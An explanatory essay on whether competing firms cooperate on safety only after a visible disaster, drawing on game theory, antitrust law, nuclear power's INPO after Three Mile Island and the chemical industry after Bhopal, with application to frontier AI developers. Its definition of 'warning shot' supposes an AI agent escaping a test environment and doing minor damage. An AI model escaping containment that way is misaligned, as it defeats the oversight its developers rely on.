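# Do rival firms cooperate on safety only after a visible disaster?

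## What the claim says, and why rivals seldom cooperate on safety unprompted

Safety cooperation means competing firms acting together to reduce harm from their products or operations, with each giving something up to do so. They may fund a body that inspects all their plants, sign a common code of practice, or pool their accident records to learn from each other's mistakes. American nuclear operators have run an inspection body since the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, and chemical makers have a safety code, Responsible Care, that spread after the gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984. Such cases suggest the general claim that rival firms cooperate on safety only after a visible disaster.

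The claim bears on frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their incidents in 2026 caused alarm but no mass harm. A similar claim already circulates among them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that one AI chief executive had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. But that prediction is about governments, which can regulate an industry even if its firms don't cooperate.

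The claim has two parts. The necessity claim is that durable safety cooperation never arises without a visible disaster. A single clear case of lasting cooperation in an industry that had suffered no such disaster would refute it. The sufficiency claim is that a visible disaster brings about durable cooperation, which is false if any industry had a disaster and built nothing lasting afterward. Strictly, "only after" asserts just necessity, but anyone who expects a catastrophe to bring AI developers together is also assuming sufficiency.

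The strict versions are probably too easy to refute, since a single counterexample can disprove either half. The looser versions are more interesting: disasters greatly raise the odds of cooperation, and cooperation is rare without one. Testing them requires counting cases, including industries that had neither a disaster nor cooperation.

### Terms

Cooperation counts as durable here if it still operates, and its members still bear costs, at least five years after it began. A joint statement that commits nobody to any expense does not qualify, however sincere. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft formed in 2023, cannot qualify before 2028.

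A visible disaster is a sudden event with severe actual or feared harm that the public attributes to an industry. Because feared harm counts, the definition covers Three Mile Island, where the alarm was far greater than the measured injuries. It excludes slow harms such as those of asbestos, which killed many more people than most explosions have.

A near miss is an event that did little or no harm but could easily have done much more, such as two airliners passing within metres of each other on a runway. The public may never hear of it, but some regulators collect reports of such events. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reports of many precursors to large-scale harm, even when the event itself came nowhere near causing any.

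"Warning shot" comes from debates on AI and means an incident short of catastrophe that shows the danger clearly enough to change behaviour. For example, an AI agent might escape a test environment and do minor damage, leading its developer's rivals to tighten their own containment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, instead uses the term for a limited disaster that does not threaten human existence. By that definition, many warning shots would also be visible disasters. Unlike a near miss, which is defined by what might have happened, a warning shot is defined by how people respond. The term is therefore awkward as the name of a cause, because if an event counts only when it changes behaviour, warning shots change behaviour by definition. The open question is which incidents will have that effect, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*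 (2025), a research agenda, calls for historical case studies of it.

Three other possible causes of cooperation often accompany a disaster. Regulatory threat is firms' expectation that government will impose costly rules if they do not act themselves. For example, battery makers might publish a joint standard before legislators vote on a bill about battery fires. Reputational contagion is the loss that one firm's accident causes to competitors that did nothing wrong, as when one cruise ship sinks and travellers cancel with every line. Shared liability is an insurance or legal arrangement under which one firm's accident costs the others money. For example, when one member of a mutual insurer loses a refinery to fire, all the members pay higher premiums.

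Contagion depends on what customers believe, so it can fade as they forget. Shared liability is set by a contract or statute and lasts as long as that document remains in force. A regulatory threat can arise without an accident, from a scandal or an election. After a large accident, all three may be present within weeks, and such a case cannot by itself show which of them led the firms to cooperate.

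### Free riding in a two-firm game

Rivals seldom cooperate on safety unprompted, even when safer operations would benefit them all. The usual explanation is free riding, where a firm benefits from others' safety efforts without making its own.

In a simple example, two rival firms each decide whether to adopt a safety measure that costs 3. Each adoption gives each of the two firms a benefit of 2, because fewer accidents anywhere in the industry mean calmer customers and fewer new rules. If both adopt, each receives 4, pays 3 and gains 1. If only one adopts, it receives 2, pays 3 and loses 1, while its rival gains 2 without paying. If neither adopts, both get 0.

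If its rival adopts, a firm gets 2 by staying out and 1 by adopting. If its rival stays out, the firm gets 0 by staying out and −1 by adopting. Staying out is better by 1 in either case, so both firms stay out and get 0 when they could have had 1 each. This can happen even if neither firm is ignorant or callous. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives a real example. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. On Felstead's reading, none could be confident that the others would follow.

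At least two changes could lead firms to adopt. One is a penalty of 2 on any firm that does not adopt. Another is an event that raises the benefit per adopter from 2 to 4. The table shows one firm's payoff under each.

| | Both adopt | It adopts alone | Only its rival adopts | Neither adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Penalty of 2 for not adopting | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
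| Benefit per adopter rises to 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

With the penalty, adopting beats staying out by 1 whatever the rival does (1 against 0, or −1 against −2). The same is true with the larger benefit (5 against 4, or 1 against 0). In general, a firm adopts when the benefit from its own adoption plus the penalty it avoids exceeds the cost. For firms to adopt in the original game, the penalty must therefore be more than 1, or the benefit more than 3.

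A disaster is enough to produce cooperation only if it raises the benefit past the threshold. One that lifts the benefit from 2 to 2.8 may horrify everyone in the industry and still leave each firm better off staying out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly concludes that an AI warning shot will do little unless it changes the payoffs. The increase must also last. If the benefit jumps to 4 because customers are frightened and falls back to 2 once they forget, free riding returns, unless the firms have meanwhile set up a penalty that remains after the fear fades.

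A regulatory threat is less reliable than the penalty in the table, because it usually applies to the whole industry. Suppose the government will impose rules that cost each firm 2 unless both adopt. A firm that expects its rival to adopt gets 1 by adopting and 0 by staying out, so it adopts. A firm that expects its rival to stay out gets −3 by adopting and −2 by staying out, so it stays out too. Both adopting and both staying out are therefore stable, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

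The game also has only one round. Firms that meet year after year can stop cooperating when another firm defects. This may sustain cooperation without any formal penalty, but only if firms can see who has defected, which is one reason inspection and reporting matter so much in the arrangements that have lasted.

### What competition law allows

Rivals usually need an agreement to set up a penalty, and agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law (antitrust law in the US). Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the two standards that courts mainly apply. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But agreements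 to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are ordinarily illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without examining the justification.

Sharing safety information is comparatively easy to defend. When two firms tell each other how a valve failed, customers can still buy the same products at prices each firm sets alone, and a court can give weight to the accidents avoided. The legal risk grows if the firms also discuss prices, customers or launch dates. Congress has also protected some cooperation by statute. Standards bodies get the rule of reason for their standard-setting work, and an exemption already covers the sharing of cybersecurity information, as an article in Lawfare notes.

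An agreement to limit output is much harder to defend, because the firms have agreed to reduce what customers can buy. Felstead considers AI developers that pause development when a model shows dangerous capabilities. A company that pauses on its own faces little legal risk, since Section 1 requires an agreement. A contract to pause together risks per se condemnation. If each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, whose findings about one can halt the others, the arrangement is easier to defend, but its legality is still uncertain. A pause required by statute raises no antitrust problem.

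Firms also cannot count on a safety motive to protect them from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead points out that the features that make a pause hold (commitment, verification, and consequences for defectors) also establish that an agreement exists. A penalty that solves the free-rider problem is therefore also evidence a plaintiff can use against the firms.

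There are good reasons for the suspicion. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of short opinions from antitrust experts, noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Most contributors opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies, though many would welcome guidance from the enforcement agencies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for public comment on a possible replacement.

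It is hard to judge from outside how much antitrust law deters joint safety work and how much it merely gives firms an excuse to avoid it. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information about attempts to copy their models but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Still, firms do risk being sued. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they based the complaint almost entirely on the companies' public statements.

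### Loke's survey and the selection problem

Free riding and antitrust risk are both reasons to expect voluntary safety cooperation to be uncommon. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a survey that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2021, Loke looked for cases in which private actors had coordinated to reduce a technology's risks to third parties, with minimal government involvement. Loke found 20 candidates through web searches, the academic literature and colleagues. After spending an hour or two on each, Loke scored them for resemblance to AI development, judged seven somewhat similar, and examined the six for which there was enough information.

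Two of the six efforts were more successful than the rest. In 1939 and 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and others worked to keep nuclear research out of German hands, and in 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The other four, including attempts by biology journals, makers of synthetic DNA and nanotechnology researchers, had mixed results or failed.

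Loke found five factors that seemed to make such efforts more likely. The risk was salient, meaning some event had made it seem plausible. Government looked ready to step in if nobody else acted. The field was small enough for its leading people to know one another. Gatekeepers, such as journals or large corporate customers, supported the effort. Eminent scientists supported it too. No single factor was decisive. Fear of regulation, for instance, was a large motive at Asilomar but apparently absent from Szilard's campaign. The most successful efforts had nearly all five factors to a high degree.

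Salience is a much weaker condition than disaster, so "salient risk" does not support the claim that a disaster is necessary. War made the danger vivid for Szilard's colleagues. Loke lists two prompts for Asilomar, experimental results that looked hazardous and a new international norm against biological weapons, and neither was an accident. Both successes also involved scientists deciding what to study or publish, not firms with sales at stake, so neither is safety cooperation in the sense used here.

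Loke calls the survey's ratings "uncertain and highly subjective". The survey covers only six cases, many of them from biotechnology, and Loke found it hard to separate the factors or say how much each mattered. Because the search was for specific, concrete efforts, it probably missed industries where self-governance developed gradually, with no dramatic beginning. A counterexample to the necessity claim would most likely be an industry of that kind.

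These caveats reflect a more general selection problem, because a study of successful arrangements alone cannot show what caused them. Imagine 100 industries, of which ten built durable safety cooperation, nine of them after a disaster. Suppose 81 of the other 90 had disasters too. Cooperation then followed in nine of the 90 industries that had a disaster and arose in one of the ten that did not, a rate of 10 per cent in both groups. Disasters make no difference in this example, but a researcher who read only the ten success stories would see that nine followed a disaster and could mistake that for strong evidence that disasters matter.

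Successful arrangements are still the right place to test whether a disaster is strictly necessary, since one durable success without a prior disaster would refute the claim. Finding that every success followed a disaster would prove less. Most hazardous industries that survive long enough have some disaster in their past, so nearly any arrangement can be said to have followed one, and the argument has to rely largely on the gap in time and the founders' stated reasons. Loke did include failures, and the nanotechnology effort is useful because its risk was never very salient. It shows what can happen without alarm, but it cannot test whether a disaster is sufficient. That test requires industries that had both the alarm and the deaths and still did not cooperate, which are harder to find because there is no founding organisation to have kept records.

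## A disaster that threatened every operator: nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power is the best-known case of companies building lasting safety cooperation after a disaster. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open on the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained away while the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and the plant's owner bore most of the measurable damage. In *Three Mile Island and Bhopal* (1986), Ahearne put the cleanup cost at more than a billion dollars and wrote that the accident nearly bankrupted the utility and its parent company.

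Within nine months of the accident, US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades every commercial nuclear plant in the country. Its members still fund it 47 years later, so it counts as durable.

### How the utilities came together

Before 1979, the utilities cooperated through a trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, and a joint research body, the Electric Power Research Institute. But they seldom cooperated on how to run a reactor, and they had no common body to inspect their plants. Officials remembered each utility behaving like an "island unto itself", according to Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), as quoted by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

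This isolation was dangerous. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design. The reactor was at low power and its operators stopped the leak in time, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who faced the same fault eighteen months later. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012) found that earlier incidents had foreshadowed all three major nuclear power accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011).

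Selby, who ran a Michigan utility, said in a late 1979 speech, *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, that nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life". By his account, the utilities formed an oversight committee of eight senior executives in April, within weeks of the accident. That committee had the research institute set up a centre to work out what had gone wrong. Another industry committee recommended a permanent institute for plant operations.

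President Carter had meanwhile appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, which reported in October. In its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", because meeting government rules did not guarantee safety. It asked for independent evaluations of plants, a systematic way to collect and share operating experience, a separate safety group in each company, and pay high enough to attract good operators.

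The industry had started work on INPO before the commissioners made these recommendations. The commissioners themselves suggested the "recently created" institute as a suitable body to carry them out. A letter from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1979), shows that its staff had read about the plan in the press by 31 July. WANO's *Our History*, from the international body that later copied INPO, nevertheless describes INPO as a response to the recommendations.

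The early start does not rule out regulatory threat as a motive. The commission, Congress and the NRC were all investigating in 1979, so any utility executive could expect stricter rules. When INPO's founders appeared before the NRC in March 1980, they preferred to talk about mutual dependence. William Lee of Duke Power, INPO's chairman, said that the utilities had wrongly equated safety with obeying regulations and now understood their "interdependence" (transcript in Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). Executives addressing their regulator had good reason to stress their own initiative, so the transcript is weak evidence of their motives, though it is better evidence of what they had agreed to pay.

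Each utility owed about $39,000 a point, with one point for joining, one for each site and half a point for each reactor. A company with two reactors on one site therefore owed three points, or about $117,000. By the day of the hearing, 54 of some 64 eligible utilities had paid and none had refused.

### How INPO grades a plant

INPO writes the standards with help from its members. The standards cover areas including maintenance, training and radiation protection, and they exceed legal requirements. About every two years, a team visits each plant to compare its practices with the standards.

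The oil spill commission said a typical team in 2010 had about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing up and reviewing their findings. Their work included watching operators handle simulated emergencies.

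INPO has since changed its pattern of plant reviews. INPO's own chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, describes full reviews by 18 to 25 experts, with smaller visits in between. A plant with a good record may get a basic team of four. Between visits, INPO staff monitor data from every plant and step in when they see a decline. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025, and these people bring what they learn about other companies' plants back to their own employers.

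At the end of an evaluation, INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5 and reports the results to the utility's chief executive. INPO posts lessons useful to other plants on a private website, without naming the plant it evaluated. The public never sees the grades, although Eugene Wilkinson, INPO's first president, told the NRC in March 1980 that he expected written results to be part of the public record.

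The chief executives hear one another's grades. At an annual conference, INPO's president takes them into a private room (26 of them in 2010) and announces every site's grade. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, most of the rest a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At dinner, in front of all the delegates, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, so the other delegates can work out which plants did not get one.

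Grades also affect insurance. Utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by its policyholders. NEIL can see the grades and charges less for sites with better ones. It also requires members to belong to INPO or prove they have equivalent oversight. As of 2010 no member had tried to prove this, and the oil spill commission expected NEIL's board to consider cancelling the cover of any utility that left INPO.

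In the two-firm game above, this penalizes the company that stays out, whether or not anyone remembers the accident. The founders intended this penalty from the beginning. Selby said in 1979 that membership would be voluntary but that he expected insurance to depend on it.

If a plant does not improve, INPO sends more teams, writes to the chief executive and finally goes to the company's board. In its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting others, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

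### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

The best-documented escalation was at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant that Philadelphia Electric ran in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. The details are public because Austin (1988), then the company's president, sent the NRC a copy.

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5. Managers were so defensive at the meeting about the grade that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986 INPO returned to check progress, and Pate went to Philadelphia to complain about the mishandling of the control rods. At the next evaluation, that autumn, INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

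On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on shift. The NRC had learned this from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its control room more professional. The utility interviewed its staff and resisted showing INPO the results until December. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

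Philadelphia Electric asked INPO to assemble a panel of industry advisers, but gave the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting them. Pate told the board committee in August 1987 that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that its improvements were unlikely to last because head office had not changed. The plant received another rating of 5 that autumn.

In January 1988 Pate wrote to the committee again. He blamed senior management for the failures and objected that only people at the plant had lost their jobs. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group.

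The oil spill commission presents Peach Bottom as the case that established INPO's authority, and says INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant. INPO appears less influential in Pate's chronology. The plant had the worst possible grade in January 1986 but was still running 14 months later, and it stopped only after whistleblowers came forward and the federal government ordered it to shut down.

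INPO had far more leverage after the shutdown, when the company could not restart the plant without the NRC's permission. Zech (1988), the NRC's chairman, required substantial changes at every level of the company. INPO helped ensure that executives as well as operators answered for what had happened. But Peach Bottom is evidence that peer pressure works when a regulator is keeping the plant shut, and is poor evidence that it would have been enough alone.

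### Paying for another company's accident

The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, also makes utilities pay for one another's accidents. Each operator must buy as much private liability insurance as the market offers. If the claims from an accident exceed that cover, every operator in the country must pay a retrospective premium, which is charged after the accident and capped by law. If claims exceeded the cover by $1 billion and the scheme included 100 reactors, the owners would pay $10 million for each reactor, however well they had run it.

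Reddy, in a short essay on insurance and safety, suggests that INPO emerged partly because operators saw that other companies' negligence could trigger these charges. The idea is reasonable, but Congress added the retrospective premiums in 1975, and the utilities did not set up an inspection body in the next four years. Neither Lee nor Selby gave the Act as a reason for founding INPO.

In March 1980, INPO's directors did discuss a different kind of insurance. The industry was setting up a mutual insurer, NEIL, to cover the cost of replacement electricity when a utility lost a reactor. As the directors described it, payments would begin six months after an accident and run at $2 million a week for the first year and $1 million a week for the second, or about $156 million in all. Because NEIL's members bear its losses, each had a new financial reason to care how the others ran their plants.

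The Price-Anderson shared-liability scheme predated the accident and had not been enough to produce INPO. The accident led to a second shared-liability arrangement, NEIL, which has since helped sustain INPO.

### The safety record and its rival explanations

US nuclear plants have improved considerably since 1980. One measure is capacity factor, a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. The national average rose from about 56 per cent in 1980 to 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000, and has been around 92 per cent in recent years.

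Capacity factor measures reliability, which is related to safety but not the same thing. More direct measures of safety have improved too. The oil spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. In its chapter of the 2026 national report, INPO says that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer, safety systems more reliable, and low grades less common, though INPO itself grades its members. Still, the US has not had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island.

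It is much harder to say how much of this is due to INPO. Every US utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT modelling study, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But at least three other things changed over the same period.

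One was federal regulation. After the accident, the NRC tightened its requirements for training and licensing operators. Ahearne, who chaired the NRC in 1980, recalled that the utilities generally resisted much higher qualifications for operators, since these would have meant paying some operators more than their managers. The utilities were setting up INPO at about the same time, and operator competence was one of its main concerns. This suggests that they wanted higher standards partly on their own terms.

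Ownership changed as well. About 64 utilities were eligible to join INPO in 1980, including some still building their first reactor, and by 2010 there were 26 operators. Larger companies with several plants could spread good practice internally. However, most of the rise in capacity factor came before 2000, and reactors began to change hands in large numbers only around then. The prospect of competition may have had an earlier effect. Owners also closed several poorly performing reactors in the 1990s, which raised the fleet's average.

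The third was experience. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts about 400 reactor-years of US operation before the accident. A fleet of 100 reactors adds that many every four years, so operators would probably have improved without INPO. INPO may have helped them learn faster by telling every plant about the others' mistakes, but nobody can observe how fast they would have learned without it.

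Reliability also saves operators money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors then running. If membership prevents one shutdown per reactor every ten years, it roughly pays for itself, even without counting the accidents avoided. Companies are less tempted to free ride when they get most of their money back. These savings may also affect which safety work gets done. Blandford and May found that the industry more often acted on lessons that improved efficiency than on those that required immediate spending to guard against an uncertain disaster.

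### Davis-Besse and INPO's critics

Davis-Besse suggests how much the whole system could miss. The Ohio plant had another alarming failure in June 1985, when a relief valve again stuck open and operators had to run to the basement to restart feedwater pumps by hand. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* retells the story from Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk, *Safe Enough?*

The worst discovery came at the Davis-Besse plant in March 2002. Leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to let it run until February. A reviewer for the Society of Environmental Journalists called Davis-Besse a near-disaster.

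The plant was an INPO member, but INPO's regular evaluations had not found the hole. The NRC's inspectors had missed it too, so Davis-Besse is not an argument for federal inspection over peer inspection. It shows that a second set of inspectors adds less protection when both sets can overlook the same thing. It also limits what can be concluded from the good statistics, because a plant can produce plenty of electricity while its reactor lid corrodes.

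The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted INPO for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism. It has also asked whether an organisation can be impartial when the companies it judges fund it. Both complaints are hard to settle because INPO's grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they are too generous. Secrecy probably makes managers more candid with visiting peers, though, and Blandford and May consider INPO a good balance of transparency and privacy.

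Rees still offers the fullest defence of INPO, describing its work as communitarian regulation. In this account, the utilities came to see themselves as a community with shared standards, and they disciplined members who fell short. Peach Bottom fits fairly well, since executives from other companies joined in the criticism. But the book appeared in 1994, before the largest gains in output were complete and eight years before the discovery at Davis-Besse. Rees also examines only one case, a success, which creates a selection problem.

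### What the accident itself contributed

Several of the conditions that made INPO workable existed before March 1979. The NRC could already close a plant, and the Price-Anderson Act already spread liability. The utilities also hardly competed. Nearly all had a regional monopoly and charged prices set by a state commission, so a company could lend its best engineers to another without losing customers. It could often pass the cost of safety measures on to its customers, and Carter urged the state commissions to allow this promptly. Agreements between such companies also raise fewer antitrust worries than agreements between direct competitors.

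Those conditions had not led to joint inspections. The accident led utilities to believe that one badly run plant could end the industry. Rees describes them as uniting against "a mutual internal threat", meaning the unsafe companies among them. By Wallace's count, companies cancelled 100 planned plants after the accident, though rising costs and weak demand for electricity had already hurt the market for new ones.

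The case is therefore good evidence that a disaster can start safety cooperation. It is less clear that a disaster was necessary, because the accident also made the threat of regulation much stronger, and an equally strong and credible threat might have had the same effect without an accident.

Fear of another accident probably did not keep INPO going alone. Ahearne roughly estimated that the impact of Three Mile Island halved about every two years. At that rate, only a sixteenth would have remained by the Peach Bottom shutdown. By then INPO was supported by NEIL's insurance terms and the NRC, and its members were used to judging one another.

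Those supports matter again now that new companies are entering the industry. Camacho reported in April 2026 that several reactor start-ups have been reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Most of the start-ups have not yet built a reactor, and some say they may join later. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the NRC had not settled its oversight of very small reactors.

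The NRC plans to inspect plants less, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Even if he is right, INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests its influence depends partly on a regulator willing to shut plants. Fewer federal inspections could therefore weaken INPO as well.

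### A weaker copy abroad

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led nuclear operators worldwide to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Like INPO, WANO sends teams of peers to review plants and circulates lessons from accidents. It has more than 120 members with over 430 reactors, and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. INPO runs the Atlanta centre.

WANO has lasted, but it has much less power over its members than INPO does. Blandford and May describe it as an advisory body and think that differences in national laws, policies and priorities make INPO's model hard to extend abroad. There is no world regulator to close a plant that ignores WANO's advice, and WANO's members don't all depend on one insurer that can make cover conditional on taking part. WANO can embarrass a negligent operator in front of its peers, but it has few other ways to put pressure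 on that operator.

WANO was more than 20 years old when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima plant in Japan in 2011. According to Blandford and May, people had anticipated such a wave but disregarded the possibility. A 1999 flood at Le Blayais, a French plant, released no radioactivity but should have been a warning to operators elsewhere. Blandford and May conclude that the means of making operators learn from one another have often been inadequate, especially across borders.

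Foreign operators had at least as much to lose from one another's accidents as American ones did. Germany eventually closed all its reactors after the accident at Fukushima, in Japan. But WANO had no regulator or insurer that could act on this shared danger.

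## Damage to a shared reputation: the chemical industry after Bhopal

The deadliest industrial accident on record happened on 3 December 1984, when methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and drifted over the neighbouring districts. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* puts the deaths at 3,000 to 10,000, and some other estimates reach 20,000.

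Five years later, the main trade association of US chemical makers launched Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice that every member had to adopt. It counts as durable because it is still running. INPO had the backing of a federal regulator and an insurer, but Responsible Care began with no outside inspectors and no real penalties, and its members competed for customers. It therefore gives some idea of what fear for a shared reputation can achieve with little other support.

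### A reputation held in common

Few people can tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, because they never see inside the plants and the products are much the same. So an accident at one company hurts the reputation of the others. The same happens in other industries. When contaminated spinach made the news in the United States, sales of all salad products fell.

Barnett and King compare an industry's reputation to a fishery. Each fisher gains from an extra catch, but all of them lose when stocks collapse. Similarly, a company that skimps on maintenance keeps the savings, but if its plant explodes, its competitors' reputations suffer too. Barnett and King draw on the economist Jean Tirole, who argued that outsiders judge people by their group when they cannot observe individuals well. Newcomers can then suffer for the misdeeds of members who left long ago.

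Governments and insurers sometimes treat a whole industry alike for practical reasons. The US government could not tell which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the cleanup. One insurance broker said that Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no" to companies that handled chemicals, even those whose work posed no danger to the public.

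Chemical executives talked as if they shared a reputation. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman, called Bhopal an industry issue and not a Carbide issue, though he had an interest in spreading the blame. Dave Buzelli of Dow Chemical is more credible because his company had done nothing wrong. He recalled learning that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt", no matter how good Dow's own record was.

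Opinion polls support him. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 per cent. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. However, the polls cover a decade, and Bhopal was the worst of several well-publicised events in that period.

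### How an event study measures contagion

Economists use event studies, rather than polls, to estimate what another firm's accident costs a company. An event study compares the company's share price after the accident with what it would probably have been without it.

The method starts from the company's usual relationship with the stock market. Barnett and King estimated this from roughly a year of trading before each accident, using the equation

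expected return = *a* + *B* × market return

where *a* is a constant and *B* (beta) measures how strongly the share price responds to the market. The abnormal return on any day is the actual return minus the expected one. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

In the invented example below, a rival's plant explodes just before the first day. The company has an *a* of zero and a *B* of 1.2, so its shares usually rise 1.2 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent. All figures are percentages.

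| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market return | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Expected return | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Actual return | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Abnormal return | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.1 |

The company's shares rose slightly over the week, but they would have been expected to rise 1.2 per cent without the explosion, so the cumulative abnormal return is −1.1 per cent. If the company was worth $5 billion, its shareholders lost about $55 million because of an accident at another firm.

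Earlier event studies had found similar losses in several industries. When a drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell 1 per cent on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Shares in electric utilities fell after Three Mile Island.

An event study is of limited use for separating the possible causes of cooperation, because share prices reflect everything that investors expect to affect profits, including lost customers, more expensive insurance and stricter rules. The share price alone does not show whether a fall of 1.1 per cent came mostly from reputational contagion or mostly from the threat of regulation.

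### What Barnett and King found

Barnett and King searched newspaper archives for industrial accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They found 359 candidates and could establish the essential facts for 123. They dropped 15 accidents that hurt nobody, 15 that coincided with other news about the company, and Bhopal itself, because it was so extreme. For each of the remaining 92, they calculated the cumulative abnormal return of the other companies with chemical operations. The sample covered 735 companies and had 30,751 observations, each pairing one accident with one company not at fault.

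The companies that had the accidents lost an average of about 1 per cent of their value in the following days. Other companies in the same line of business lost an average of about 0.3 per cent per accident before Bhopal, about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, and a negligible amount from 1990.

One would expect this pattern if a disaster made contagion worse and the industry then organised to reduce it. The evidence that contagion got worse is weaker than the number of observations suggests. Only 4 per cent of them come from before Bhopal, which probably amounts to a handful of accidents. Chemical shares also tend to move together, so the reactions of hundreds of companies to the same explosion are not independent measurements.

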